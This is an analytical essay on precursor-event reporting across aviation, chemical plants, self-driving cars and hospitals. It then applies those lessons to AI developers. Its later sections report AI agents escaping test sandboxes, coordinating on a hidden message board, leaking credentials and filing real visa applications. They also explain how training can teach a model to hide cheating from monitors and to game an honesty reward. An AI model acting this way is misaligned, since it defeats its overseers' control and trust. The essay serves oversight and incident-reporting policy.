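These systems all depend on someone noticing an event and deciding to report it, but flight-data monitoring does not. Aircraft recorders store measurements such as speed, height and engine temperature, and software compares each flight's measurements with set limits. The recorders capture a steep, fast approach like that of Southwest Flight 1455 whether or not the crew think it is worth reporting.

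The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, requires airlines to run a flight-data analysis programme for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kilograms, which includes every Boeing 737. The programme must be non-punitive and must protect the sources of the data.

In the United States, airlines can choose whether to join the Flight Operational Quality Assurance programme. Those that join agree a plan with the FAA and share combined data that does not identify crews. The FAA promises not to use the data for enforcement except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. Tamuz names United as an early champion of the programme and notes that other airlines supported similar ones.

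A requirement gives better coverage because airlines with poor practices cannot opt out. A voluntary program gives airlines and pilots more say over how others use the data, which may make them more willing to examine it closely. Both approaches keep the data from being used for punishment.

Airlines can also pool what they record. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations Concept Note 1* (2022) names three programmes that do this, one American, one European and one from the international airline industry. Pooling matters most for rare events, for the same reason it helped at Las Vegas.

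Before the TWA crash, flight data would have revealed only part of what went wrong on United's flight. A recording would have shown the aircraft descending to 1,800 feet, but software would have flagged this only if it had been programmed with the point on the approach where that altitude became safe. The data could not have shown that the crew had misunderstood the clearance, so an investigator needed the pilots to explain that.

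### How detection and penalties changed what people reported

The sociologist Michal Tamuz studied what happened when air traffic control centres began to detect errors automatically. By 1986 the FAA was using computers that recorded each time two aircraft came closer than the rules allowed. The computers counted these events more reliably than people did, but because they used narrow definitions, they mostly detected dangers the FAA already knew about.

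Tamuz found that the number of voluntary reports also varies with people's reasons for filing them. Suppose a pilot has strayed from an assigned altitude, a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000, and the FAA has a 10% chance of finding out.

| Pilot's choice | Expected penalty at 10% chance of detection | Expected penalty at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| Report to the FAA without protection | $20,000 | $20,000 |
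| Report to NASA with anonymity only | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| Report to NASA with anonymity and a waiver | $0 | $0 |

Anonymity removes the penalty for honesty, and the waiver adds a reward. That reward is worth only $2,000 when detection is unlikely but $18,000 when detection is automated. Better automatic detection should therefore produce more voluntary reports of the events it covers, even if pilots make no more mistakes than before.

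The record fits this prediction. Altitude deviations reported to NASA's system rose from nearly 570 in 1983 to about 10,000 in 1990 (Pope, 1993, *Research Identifies Common Errors Behind Altitude Deviations*). Pilots are very unlikely to have become 17 times worse at holding their altitude in seven years. The new computers plausibly caused much of the rise, although these totals alone cannot separate their effect from those of heavier traffic and greater awareness of the reporting system.

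The content of reports reflects the same incentives. Tamuz describes some that give little more than the altitude and the deviation, apparently to secure protection from the FAA. Others explain in detail how a violation could have led to an accident. A third group describes dangers that involved no violation, so the people reporting them gained nothing from the waiver. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions. That is strong evidence that many people report out of concern for safety, but it doesn't show how many of the other 58% would be filed without the waiver.

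Penalties also affected how officials classified events. Tamuz describes a near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport that controllers did not report because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. When two aircraft came too close, the FAA recorded the event as a controller's error or a pilot's deviation, depending on who was responsible, and stored the two kinds in separate databases. This separation was reasonable for deciding whom to discipline, but it made causes the two kinds shared harder to find.

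### What BP was measuring at Texas City

The chemical industry's best-known failure to learn from precursors happened at a site with encouraging safety figures. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that made petrol components when they overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a stack open to the air. Its vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people.

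Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that cannot issue fines, found that there had been many warning signs at the unit. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same stack several times before, and operators had often let the liquid in the tower rise too high during earlier start-ups. Managers had treated the high levels as normal and had not replaced the stack with a safer system that would burn off escaping gas.

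At the board's urging, BP appointed an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases at its refineries. BP had worked hard on personal safety (preventing falls, cuts and vehicle accidents) but had given much less attention to process safety (keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment).

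BP's managers therefore had an incentive to lower the injury rate, from which they could learn little about the tower. The rate included sprained ankles but not clouds of vapour that drifted away without igniting.

### Four tiers of warning

The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry develop common measures of process safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published API 754, a standard that sorts events and conditions into four tiers.

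| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with the more serious consequences, or above a set quantity | A large escape of flammable gas |
| 2 | Smaller releases, or those with lesser consequences | A leak that causes a minor injury |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Liquid in a tower rises above its safe limit |
| 4 | Weaknesses in day-to-day safety work | Overdue inspections of relief valves |

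Companies are meant to publish their Tier 1 and Tier 2 events and to use the lower tiers mainly inside each plant. This is because two companies can compare large gas leaks fairly easily, but the number of times a safety system operates depends on how each plant is designed.

The tiers do not exactly match the distinction between incidents and precursor events. A large enough gas release counts as Tier 1 because of its size, even if the wind carries the gas away and nobody is hurt. This is valuable because, under such a standard, some of the earlier vapour releases at Texas City could have appeared in the company's most prominent figures. The high liquid levels there would have been Tier 3 events. Tier 4 covers leading indicators.

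The standard gives companies a shared vocabulary, but it is a recommended practice, and the duty to investigate comes from federal law.

### The duty to investigate what could have happened

In 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued its process safety rule for sites that hold more than set amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. Employers must investigate every incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. They must begin within 48 hours, and the team must include someone who understands the process.

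The investigation team must write a report on what happened, what contributed to it and what the team recommends. The employer must then promptly resolve each recommendation, record what it did, discuss the findings with affected workers and keep the report for five years. The law requires this even when nobody was hurt. Employers do not have to send each report to the government, but inspectors can ask to see them.

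This design avoids some of the problem of reporting thresholds, since a company cannot ignore an event merely because it did no damage. But the employer is the first to judge what "could reasonably" have happened, and an operator who considers a high liquid level normal will not ask whether it could have led to an explosion. Inspectors also see only a small fraction of plants in any year.

Texas City is strong evidence that the duty was not enough. The duty had been in force for almost 13 years when the tower overflowed, yet the refinery did not treat many of its warnings as events to investigate. NASA's system removed a reason for pilots to stay silent, but the process safety rule relied on managers to recognise a danger that their performance measures largely hid. API 754 addressed that weakness by including some of these events in performance measures.

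### Did safety improve?

NASA says it cannot know how many accidents its system has prevented. But the system contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight, and to training that encourages crew members to challenge each other's mistakes. Its alerts have also led to corrected charts and clearer runway markings. However, an advisory committee observed in 1979 that the system had not yet caused significant changes in the organisations that run American aviation.

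A fall in airline deaths since the 1970s would by itself be weak evidence that incident reporting saved lives, because so much else changed. After TWA 514, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. That equipment could have prevented similar crashes even if nobody had filed a report.

The airline study by Madsen and colleagues is better evidence that airlines can learn from near misses, at least when the danger is obvious. But it does not isolate the effect of NASA's system or of flight-data monitoring.

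People who run newer reporting programmes are similarly cautious. The ACSF, a safety organisation for charter and business aviation, judges its data good enough to show where risk is concentrated but not to measure how much the risk has changed (ACSF, 2026). A programme can therefore help people choose what to fix long before its data can show whether the fixes worked.

The evidence from the chemical industry is weaker. Companies adopted a common count of serious releases only after Texas City, so the count cannot show whether plants became safer than they were before then. The process safety rule applied to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of American plants without it to compare against. A better test would compare how many large releases occur over the next decade at plants that investigate their Tier 3 events thoroughly and at similar plants that do not.

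## What goes wrong when precursor counts are collected or required?

Chemical companies keep most of their precursor counts within each plant, but California made one such count public for self-driving cars. From 2014, companies testing these cars on the state's roads had to report each "disengagement", roughly a moment when the test driver or the car's own system ended automated driving. Many disengagements are precursor events, because the driver takes over as a safeguard before anyone is hurt. In 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

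### Figures that nobody could compare

Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* lists the first results, which cover October 2014 to November 2015. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 341 | 424,331 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 14,945 | 57 |
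| Delphi | 405 | 16,662 | 41 |
| Nissan | 106 | 1,485 | 14 |
| Bosch | 625 | 935 | 1.5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 967 | 1,337 | 1.4 |
| Tesla | 0 | Not stated | Unknown |

In these figures, Google looks about 900 times better than Mercedes-Benz. Some of that gap was probably real, since Google had driven over 300 times as far, but the figures cannot show how much. Tesla reported no disengagements in 2015, then 182 in 550 miles in 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* notes that nearly all of the 182 happened in four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video.

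Part of the trouble was the definition of a disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted one if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. A driver who took over to be polite had nothing to report, but one who took over because they worried that a cyclist might swerve had to decide whether safety had "required" it. When the DMV abolished the rule, it described the rule as having covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, which is much broader than the rule's wording.

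Apple's reported disengagement rate fell about 6,200-fold after it narrowed what it counted. According to AppleInsider, Apple counted 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles up to June 2018, or about three per mile. It then began reporting only those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation, and counted 28 in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. Apple's cars may also have improved, but its published totals don't separate the two effects. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) points out that each company decided for itself what to report. A company that changes its definition can keep its figures comparable by applying both definitions for a few months.

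### How an easier route improves the number

Companies could also lower their counts by choosing where to drive. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the self-driving car company Cruise, complained that companies picked demonstration routes that avoided cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Vogt had a commercial interest in discrediting the measure, but a developer at the self-driving truck company Starsky made a similar point in HackerNoon, writing that Starsky might have several disengagements one week on a difficult highway and none the next week on a familiar one, without making any progress.

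Comparing companies' disengagement rates can mislead when they test on different roads. In a hypothetical case, Company A's cars go twice as far between disengagements as Company B's, both in the city and elsewhere. But if A does most of its testing in the city, where disengagements are more frequent, its overall rate could still look worse than B's.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
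| Miles per disengagement in the city | 1,000 | 500 |
| Freeway miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Miles per disengagement on freeways | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Total disengagements | 91 | 38 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 1,099 | 2,632 |

Anyone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that B is more than twice as good. The fix is to use a denominator that counts the opportunities for an event to happen. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) proposes separating results by road type, and reports a four-month test of the idea on a university's cars. Waymo (2026) argues that time of day matters too, because a weekday commute is very different from driving past nightclubs at 2 a.m. An AI developer would similarly need to separate easy tasks from hard ones, and agents with internet access from those without.

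The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that its reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also left out any service running under a deployment permit, so a company's figures could omit its most mature operations.

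People compared the companies anyway, because the reports were, according to Claims Journal (2020), the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog was still using them to criticise the delivery-robot company Nuro, whose average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro had 103 disengagements in 2024 and 244 in 2025, so the drop is too large to be chance. But it could reflect worse software, harder streets or more cautious drivers, and the averages can't separate these causes.

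Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that compliance data can be accurate and useful for monitoring but unfit for ranking systems. Companies themselves usually hold the records needed for a fair comparison, so better analysis may be less independent. They suggest that companies be open about their data and methods, and that outsiders repeat the analysis where they can.

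### What California requires now

California approved new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and its *Order to Adopt* contains the details.

| What the DMV now receives | What triggers a report |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction |
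| Immobilisations | A driverless car gets stuck |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
| Police notices | An officer alleges a traffic violation |
| Miles driven | All public-road testing in autonomous mode, reported monthly |

The braking rule is the clearest improvement, because a car's computer can apply it without anyone deciding whether an event was important. The old reports relied instead on written descriptions of uneven quality, even though, as *Mutual Benefit* (2024) notes, the cars were already recording vast amounts of detailed data.

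Braking hard is often the right thing to do, and the DMV raised its original threshold partly to avoid counting sensible manoeuvres. A company could also lower its count by making its cars brake later or more gently, which might cause a crash. Uber's test cars in Arizona already held back emergency braking to avoid false alarms. The rule's speed limit also excludes many city streets where people cross on foot.

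Companies must report system failures even if a simulation predicts that the car would have been fine, but deciding what counts as a failure still takes judgement. If a driver takes over because the software has misjudged a pedestrian, the company may argue that this was not a failure because the software worked as designed. Self-driving companies lobbied for the narrower measure. They had a fair point that many disengagements were routine, but the change may remove some real near misses from the record. Auditors could check for these by watching recordings of a random sample of the takeovers that a company did not report.

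The mileage data needed to calculate failure rates are still incomplete. Companies must give the location of each failure to within about 11 metres, but they report miles only as totals for each car and type of permit. The DMV will therefore know how many failures happened on city streets but not how many miles the cars drove there. Adding road type and time of day to the mileage reports would fix this, and the cars already record both. The failure, braking and mileage reports became due only 120 days after the rules took effect, so there is not yet a full year of data to judge them by.

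### Does a rise in reports mean more danger or more candour?

Hospitals have the opposite problem from self-driving companies, because their managers often want staff to report more. England's National Reporting and Learning System collected millions of reports of patient safety incidents after it opened in 2003. The safety researcher Carl Macrae argued in "The problem with incident reporting" (2016) that health care had borrowed incident reporting from aviation but paid too much attention to the number of reports and too little to investigating them and making changes.

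The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. If a hospital's reports rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in a year, it may have become more dangerous or its staff may have become more candid. To tell these apart, an analyst can run an audit in which reviewers search a random sample of patients' records for events and check how many the staff had reported.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if staff are more candid | Year 2, if care is more dangerous |
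|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Events found in the same number of records | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Of those, already reported | 10 (20%) | 15 (30%) | 15 (20%) |
| Estimated events in the whole hospital | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 |

A real audit would have to be larger than this one. Reviewers would need to find about 290 events in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reported share from 20% to 30%. They would also miss any event that nobody wrote in the patient's record, so the estimated totals are probably too low.

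Such estimates are possible in practice. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten smaller systems supplemented the main one. They also cite an emergency department study in which health care staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped identify them. Using several channels therefore improves coverage, provided someone matches duplicate reports.

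If an audit is too expensive, an analyst can look at events that are hard to hide, such as deaths. If reports of minor events rise while deaths from errors hold steady, that suggests people are reporting more candidly, although deaths may be too rare to reveal a real change. Automatic records are better where they exist, since they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. An AI developer has an advantage because it can log every action its agents take, then review a random sample of the logs for precursor events and check how many of them its staff had already noticed.

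### More reports than anyone can use

More reporting helps only if someone has time to act on it. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 reports a year and has five investigators who can each examine 40 events properly. Together they examine 200, or 2%. If a campaign doubles the number of reports, they still examine 200. At ten minutes each, the extra 10,000 reports also take about 1,700 hours of staff time, roughly a year's work for one full-time investigator. Using those hours for another investigator would probably do more for safety. Developers who read alerts from automated monitors face the same constraint.

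Hospitals can reduce the reporting load by counting common, well-understood events in occasional samples and asking for individual reports only of severe or unfamiliar ones. However, they may miss patterns in routine events between samples.

What happens after someone files a report also affects how honestly people report later. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely support both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. The best available fix is to run a separate system for each goal, as American aviation does with NASA and the FAA. But officials may then hold evidence of wrongdoing that they cannot use, and nobody has found a way to remove that conflict entirely.

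### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A precursor count depends on how dangerous the work is, but also on where people work, what they count and how honest they are. When a manager or regulator rewards a lower count, people can change whichever of these is easiest. A self-driving company might improve its published figure as much by taking an afternoon to choose a quieter route as by working on its software for a year. At BP's Texas City refinery, the injury rate improved while the danger of an explosion remained.

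Rewards for higher counts can also be gamed, because a hospital that wants to look candid can file thousands of trivial reports. It is safer to audit records for events and reward the share that staff had already reported. Trivial reports would barely raise that share, although staff could still influence which records the auditors see. Using several measures together also makes cheating harder, though not impossible. For example, a car that brakes too gently may produce fewer braking reports but more crashes, so tracking both can reveal the problem.

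### Training a model against its monitor

AI developers face a special form of Goodhart's law, because a model in training can adapt to a measure without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent earns an average of 0.6 points on a task for honest work and 1 point for cheating. The developer adds a monitor and subtracts a point whenever it catches the agent cheating. If the monitor catches open cheating 80% of the time, open cheating earns 0.2 points on average, so training discourages it. But if the agent happens to find a hidden way to cheat that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, hidden cheating earns 0.9 points on average, and training will favour it over honest work.

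The monitor's count can then fall while cheating increases. An agent that cheats openly in 10% of its runs triggers 80 alerts per 1,000 runs. If training leads it to cheat covertly in 50% of its runs, it triggers only 50 alerts per 1,000. A developer that tracks alerts as a leading indicator would believe its model had improved.

Anthropic saw a milder version of this in February 2026, in a Mythos Preview training run that it partly discarded. The model had learned to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. It had also begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Staff took these habits as a warning, went back to a version of the model from before it had learned them, and changed the training environments to fix the cause rather than just penalising the behaviour.

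Anthropic also tries to avoid training its models to evade its monitors. After the break-ins that summer, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It modified the version used in training environments so that the model would not have an incentive to evade it, but has not explained what it changed. It has also added technical protections to avoid accidentally training on a model's chain of thought again.

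Keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward is difficult. If a developer throws away every flagged run, the model gets no reward for cheating openly but is still rewarded for cheating that the monitor misses. Discarding whole versions of a model after an alert creates a similar pressure to cheat undetected, though probably a much weaker one, because a developer does this only occasionally.

The best available check is a second monitor that never influences training. If the first monitor's alerts fall while the second's stay level, the model has probably learned to hide from the first. This check fails if the model can evade both monitors in the same way, so people also need to read a random sample of runs that neither flagged. Fixing the tasks so that cheating earns no reward removes the incentive to cheat, but developers have to find the flaws first. No known method guarantees that a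 drop in alerts during training means the model is behaving better.

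## What can AI developers change themselves, and what would a legal duty add?

A working monitor is of little use if nobody has to act on its alerts. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May and traced it again in June, but the tests continued. Since the breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed what happens when an agent does something it should not. They did so without a legal requirement, and no law obliges them to keep the changes.

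### OpenAI's rule for pausing

In its August technical report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If staff meet both limits, the pause comes about an hour after the monitor flags the activity. On 19 July, staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert.

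The new default matters more than the speed. On 27 June, the on-call staff had confirmed that agents were moving through the research network and still saw no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alert was false to keep the run going, but they had already confirmed that it was correct.

This helps only if the alert counts as severe. In the earlier illustrative figures, a pause costs $100,000 and a breach costs $20 million, so pausing to prevent a breach is worthwhile if at least one alert in 200 would lead to one. If one severe alert in 50 would lead to a breach, 50 pauses cost $5 million and prevent $20 million of damage. But if OpenAI paused for every refused connection, and only one in 10,000 would lead to a breach, it would spend $1 billion to prevent the same damage.

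In August, OpenAI was still drawing up the triggers that would sort alerts by severity. The planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting around other organisations' security controls. Agents at OpenAI had already done the first two by the end of May. The company also plans thresholds for training runs, under which it would contain the behaviour immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next one. With such thresholds, OpenAI might have caught the research model's worsening behaviour before July.

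OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Unless that authority is clear, an engineer who stops a colleague's evaluation just before a launch takes a personal risk. Paged staff can now end an experiment, and OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page quickly. The right to approve a restart could matter just as much, because OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

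### Anthropic's automatic block

An hour can be too long once an attack is under way. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 11 July agents posted live credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first made a Hugging Face server reveal its configuration.

Anthropic therefore built a classifier that acts without waiting for a person. When it detects a model aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. Ending one task costs far less than pausing a whole evaluation, so Anthropic can tolerate many more false alarms. If a wasted run costs $20 and a breach costs $20 million, blocking pays off as long as more than one in a million flagged attempts would have led to a breach.

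The classifier's weak point is what it fails to recognise, and Anthropic's announcement does not include a miss rate. A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Anthropic found when it tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. A block that relies on network traffic would be harder to mislead than one that relies on the model's account of what it is doing.

Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found that staff had misconfigured the sandboxes in various ways and that models had used these faults, but this compromised nothing outside the sandboxes.

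The July disclosures involved environments that an outside firm had built, so Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Several of them correspond closely to what went wrong:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first asks the model to look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
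- The tester confirms that each task is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when it is not.
- The instructions tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access.
- A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes outside them.

The fourth practice takes little effort and is easy to overlook. A false statement about the environment gave Claude a reason to think that the real systems it found were simulated. An instruction applies whether or not there is a connection.

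Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and has resumed outside testing under them. It can refuse access to testers that will not commit to them, which gives it more influence over its contractors than any regulator currently has. But the public cannot tell from a tester's promise to Anthropic whether the tester kept it.

### What keeps the money coming?

Most of these reforms may not last, because they date from the weeks after a public scandal, when executives had strong reasons to fund them. Anthropic moved product engineers to security work only temporarily in the spring of 2026, and its review of training environments had already fallen behind the company's growth.

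A developer can end up reviewing a smaller share of its serious alerts without cutting its budget. Suppose it has just enough reviewers to examine every serious alert, and its agents' workload doubles every six months. If the alerts grow in proportion and the number of reviewers stays the same, after two years there will be 16 times as many alerts, and the reviewers will be able to examine about 6% of them.

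Automatic measures will probably last longer than those that rely on people. A monitor that runs on every evaluation covers new evaluations as they are added, and someone has to decide, and perhaps justify the decision, to switch it off. Human review covers a smaller share of the work as the work grows, unless someone decides to expand it. A developer could prevent this by fixing the ratio of reviewers to runs in advance, so that a team that doubles its runs must either pay for more reviewers or show that false alarms have fallen. Developers could also permanently require teams to meet exit criteria, like those Anthropic set for its teams in the spring, before starting new work.

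Boards can also help by regularly reviewing figures on monitoring. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders and a board-level Safety and Security Committee, which the company describes as independent, both help oversee safety practices. If the committee received the coverage rate, the backlog of alerts and the number of overdue repairs every quarter, directors would see a cut in monitoring as a drop in coverage as well as a saving.

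A stronger measure would put money at stake. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that developers pay a bond before joining a voluntary reporting framework and get it back in instalments as they take part in good faith. A company that stopped taking part after two years would lose the rest of its money. It would be hard to get a company to pay the bond, especially if its rivals refuse.

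None of these measures removes competitive pressure. Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from the processes needed to stop an industry-wide race to the bottom. A legal duty could help stop such a race by making rivals bear similar costs. That may be one reason OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law that, according to Constantin, it had once opposed.

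### Voluntary federal practices

The US government has begun to define precursor events without requiring anyone to report them. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA, the agencies responsible for standards, intelligence and cybersecurity, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which the administration calls "super intelligence" agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

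In the invented case of the missing sales file, the refused connection could be a near miss, and the agent's use of the open route would probably already be an incident. OpenAI's message board could have qualified as an incident in May, two months before the breach of Hugging Face. The agencies want companies to score the severity of near misses and incidents, build ways to stop an agent quickly when either occurs, and rehearse their response. They also advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently.

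In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) applies the definition to a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. An event like this is plainly a failure of control, but it fits badly into laws that apply only after death, injury or enormous damage.

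According to Hoefer, a White House task force has said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and one of its officials is designing a disclosure process. This statement may influence companies that need the government's goodwill, but it is much weaker than a statute with penalties, and a later administration could drop it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposed seven changes to state and European reporting rules. Events that year illustrate the need for each change.

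| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | OpenAI had no clear duty to report the network scan of 27 June |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards |
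| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out its own role four days later |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Anthropic discovered in August an incident that had happened in January |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Anthropic's search of its own logs made its public record look worse |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI closed the known routes, and agents soon found another |

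The first recommendation would change the most, because it would extend reporting to dangerous events that caused no harm. Officials could then learn of a weakness while the developer still has time to fix it, and see whether the same safeguard keeps failing at several companies.

The second covers internal use before release, which a duty that starts at release would miss. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

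Earlier proposals often covered AI systems only from release onward. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for a legally mandated regime for AI incidents after deployment, and compared frontier AI development to civil nuclear power and aviation. Such a regime would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the breach began in an internal test. California law already covers models from the start of training, so the second recommendation would matter most in Europe.

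The recommendations also depend on one another. If developers could delete the logs, a duty to report near misses would achieve little, and an independent investigator could not reconstruct an attack. The seventh recommendation deals with the failure that did the most damage at OpenAI, where staff knew of a danger and let the work continue.

### Who reports what, and to whom?

A law on near misses would still leave several choices open, including who reports them. Wei and Heim include near misses in their working definition of an incident, and they describe systems in which companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an event can report it to an institution responsible for AI products or their oversight. For the precursor events discussed here, the report has to come from the developer, one of its employees or a contractor, because users cannot see events such as a refused connection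 in a private training run.

The purpose of a reporting system should determine what a report contains. Wei and Heim's list of uses includes discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurance. A detailed account of one strange event is best for discovering new risks, but the other two uses require consistent counts, including a count of the runs in which nothing happened. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, which doesn't serve any of these uses well.

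Another choice is how much reporting to make compulsory. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on other industries' systems to argue for a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. In Bloomberg Government, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society proposed making reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures.

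This simple division relies on voluntary reporting, which AI developers may lack a motive to do. Aviation's voluntary system shows that people will report near misses without a legal duty, but pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting a mistake. A developer whose agents nearly escaped faces no penalty for the near miss, so an offer to waive penalties gives it no reason to report, and a report can only cause it trouble.

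Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think a report should instead be due when an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risk, for example because it was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. They suggest light reporting requirements for many such events and more demanding disclosures for the narrow categories in today's laws. They also object that a developer must now decide whether a model deceived it, and whether catastrophic risk rose, before it knows whether to report, even though reports are supposed to help officials answer those questions.

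### The case for keeping precursors voluntary

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposes mandatory reporting of most precursors. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) accepts that precursor events can be relevant to safety, but argues that voluntary channels are generally better for finding and analysing them. It argues that mandatory reports should cover precisely defined events tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm.

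Part of its case is that broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones, as happens to reviewers who face too many alerts. A developer with ten real precursor events a day would send about 900 reports a quarter. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send most of this information in periodic, aggregated reports and reserve rapid notice for the most severe events. The 900 reports would then become one table of counts, with perhaps a few detailed accounts.

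The Forum also fears that a duty would reduce voluntary sharing, because companies would tell rivals less about near misses if doing so triggered a reporting requirement. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by having the event itself trigger the duty. A developer would then have to report an escape attempt whether or not it told its rivals, so hiding the attempt from them would not help it avoid the duty.

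It is hard to assess how well the voluntary channel has worked. Forum members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The Forum's later paper describes the permitted uses at length but does not report how much members shared.

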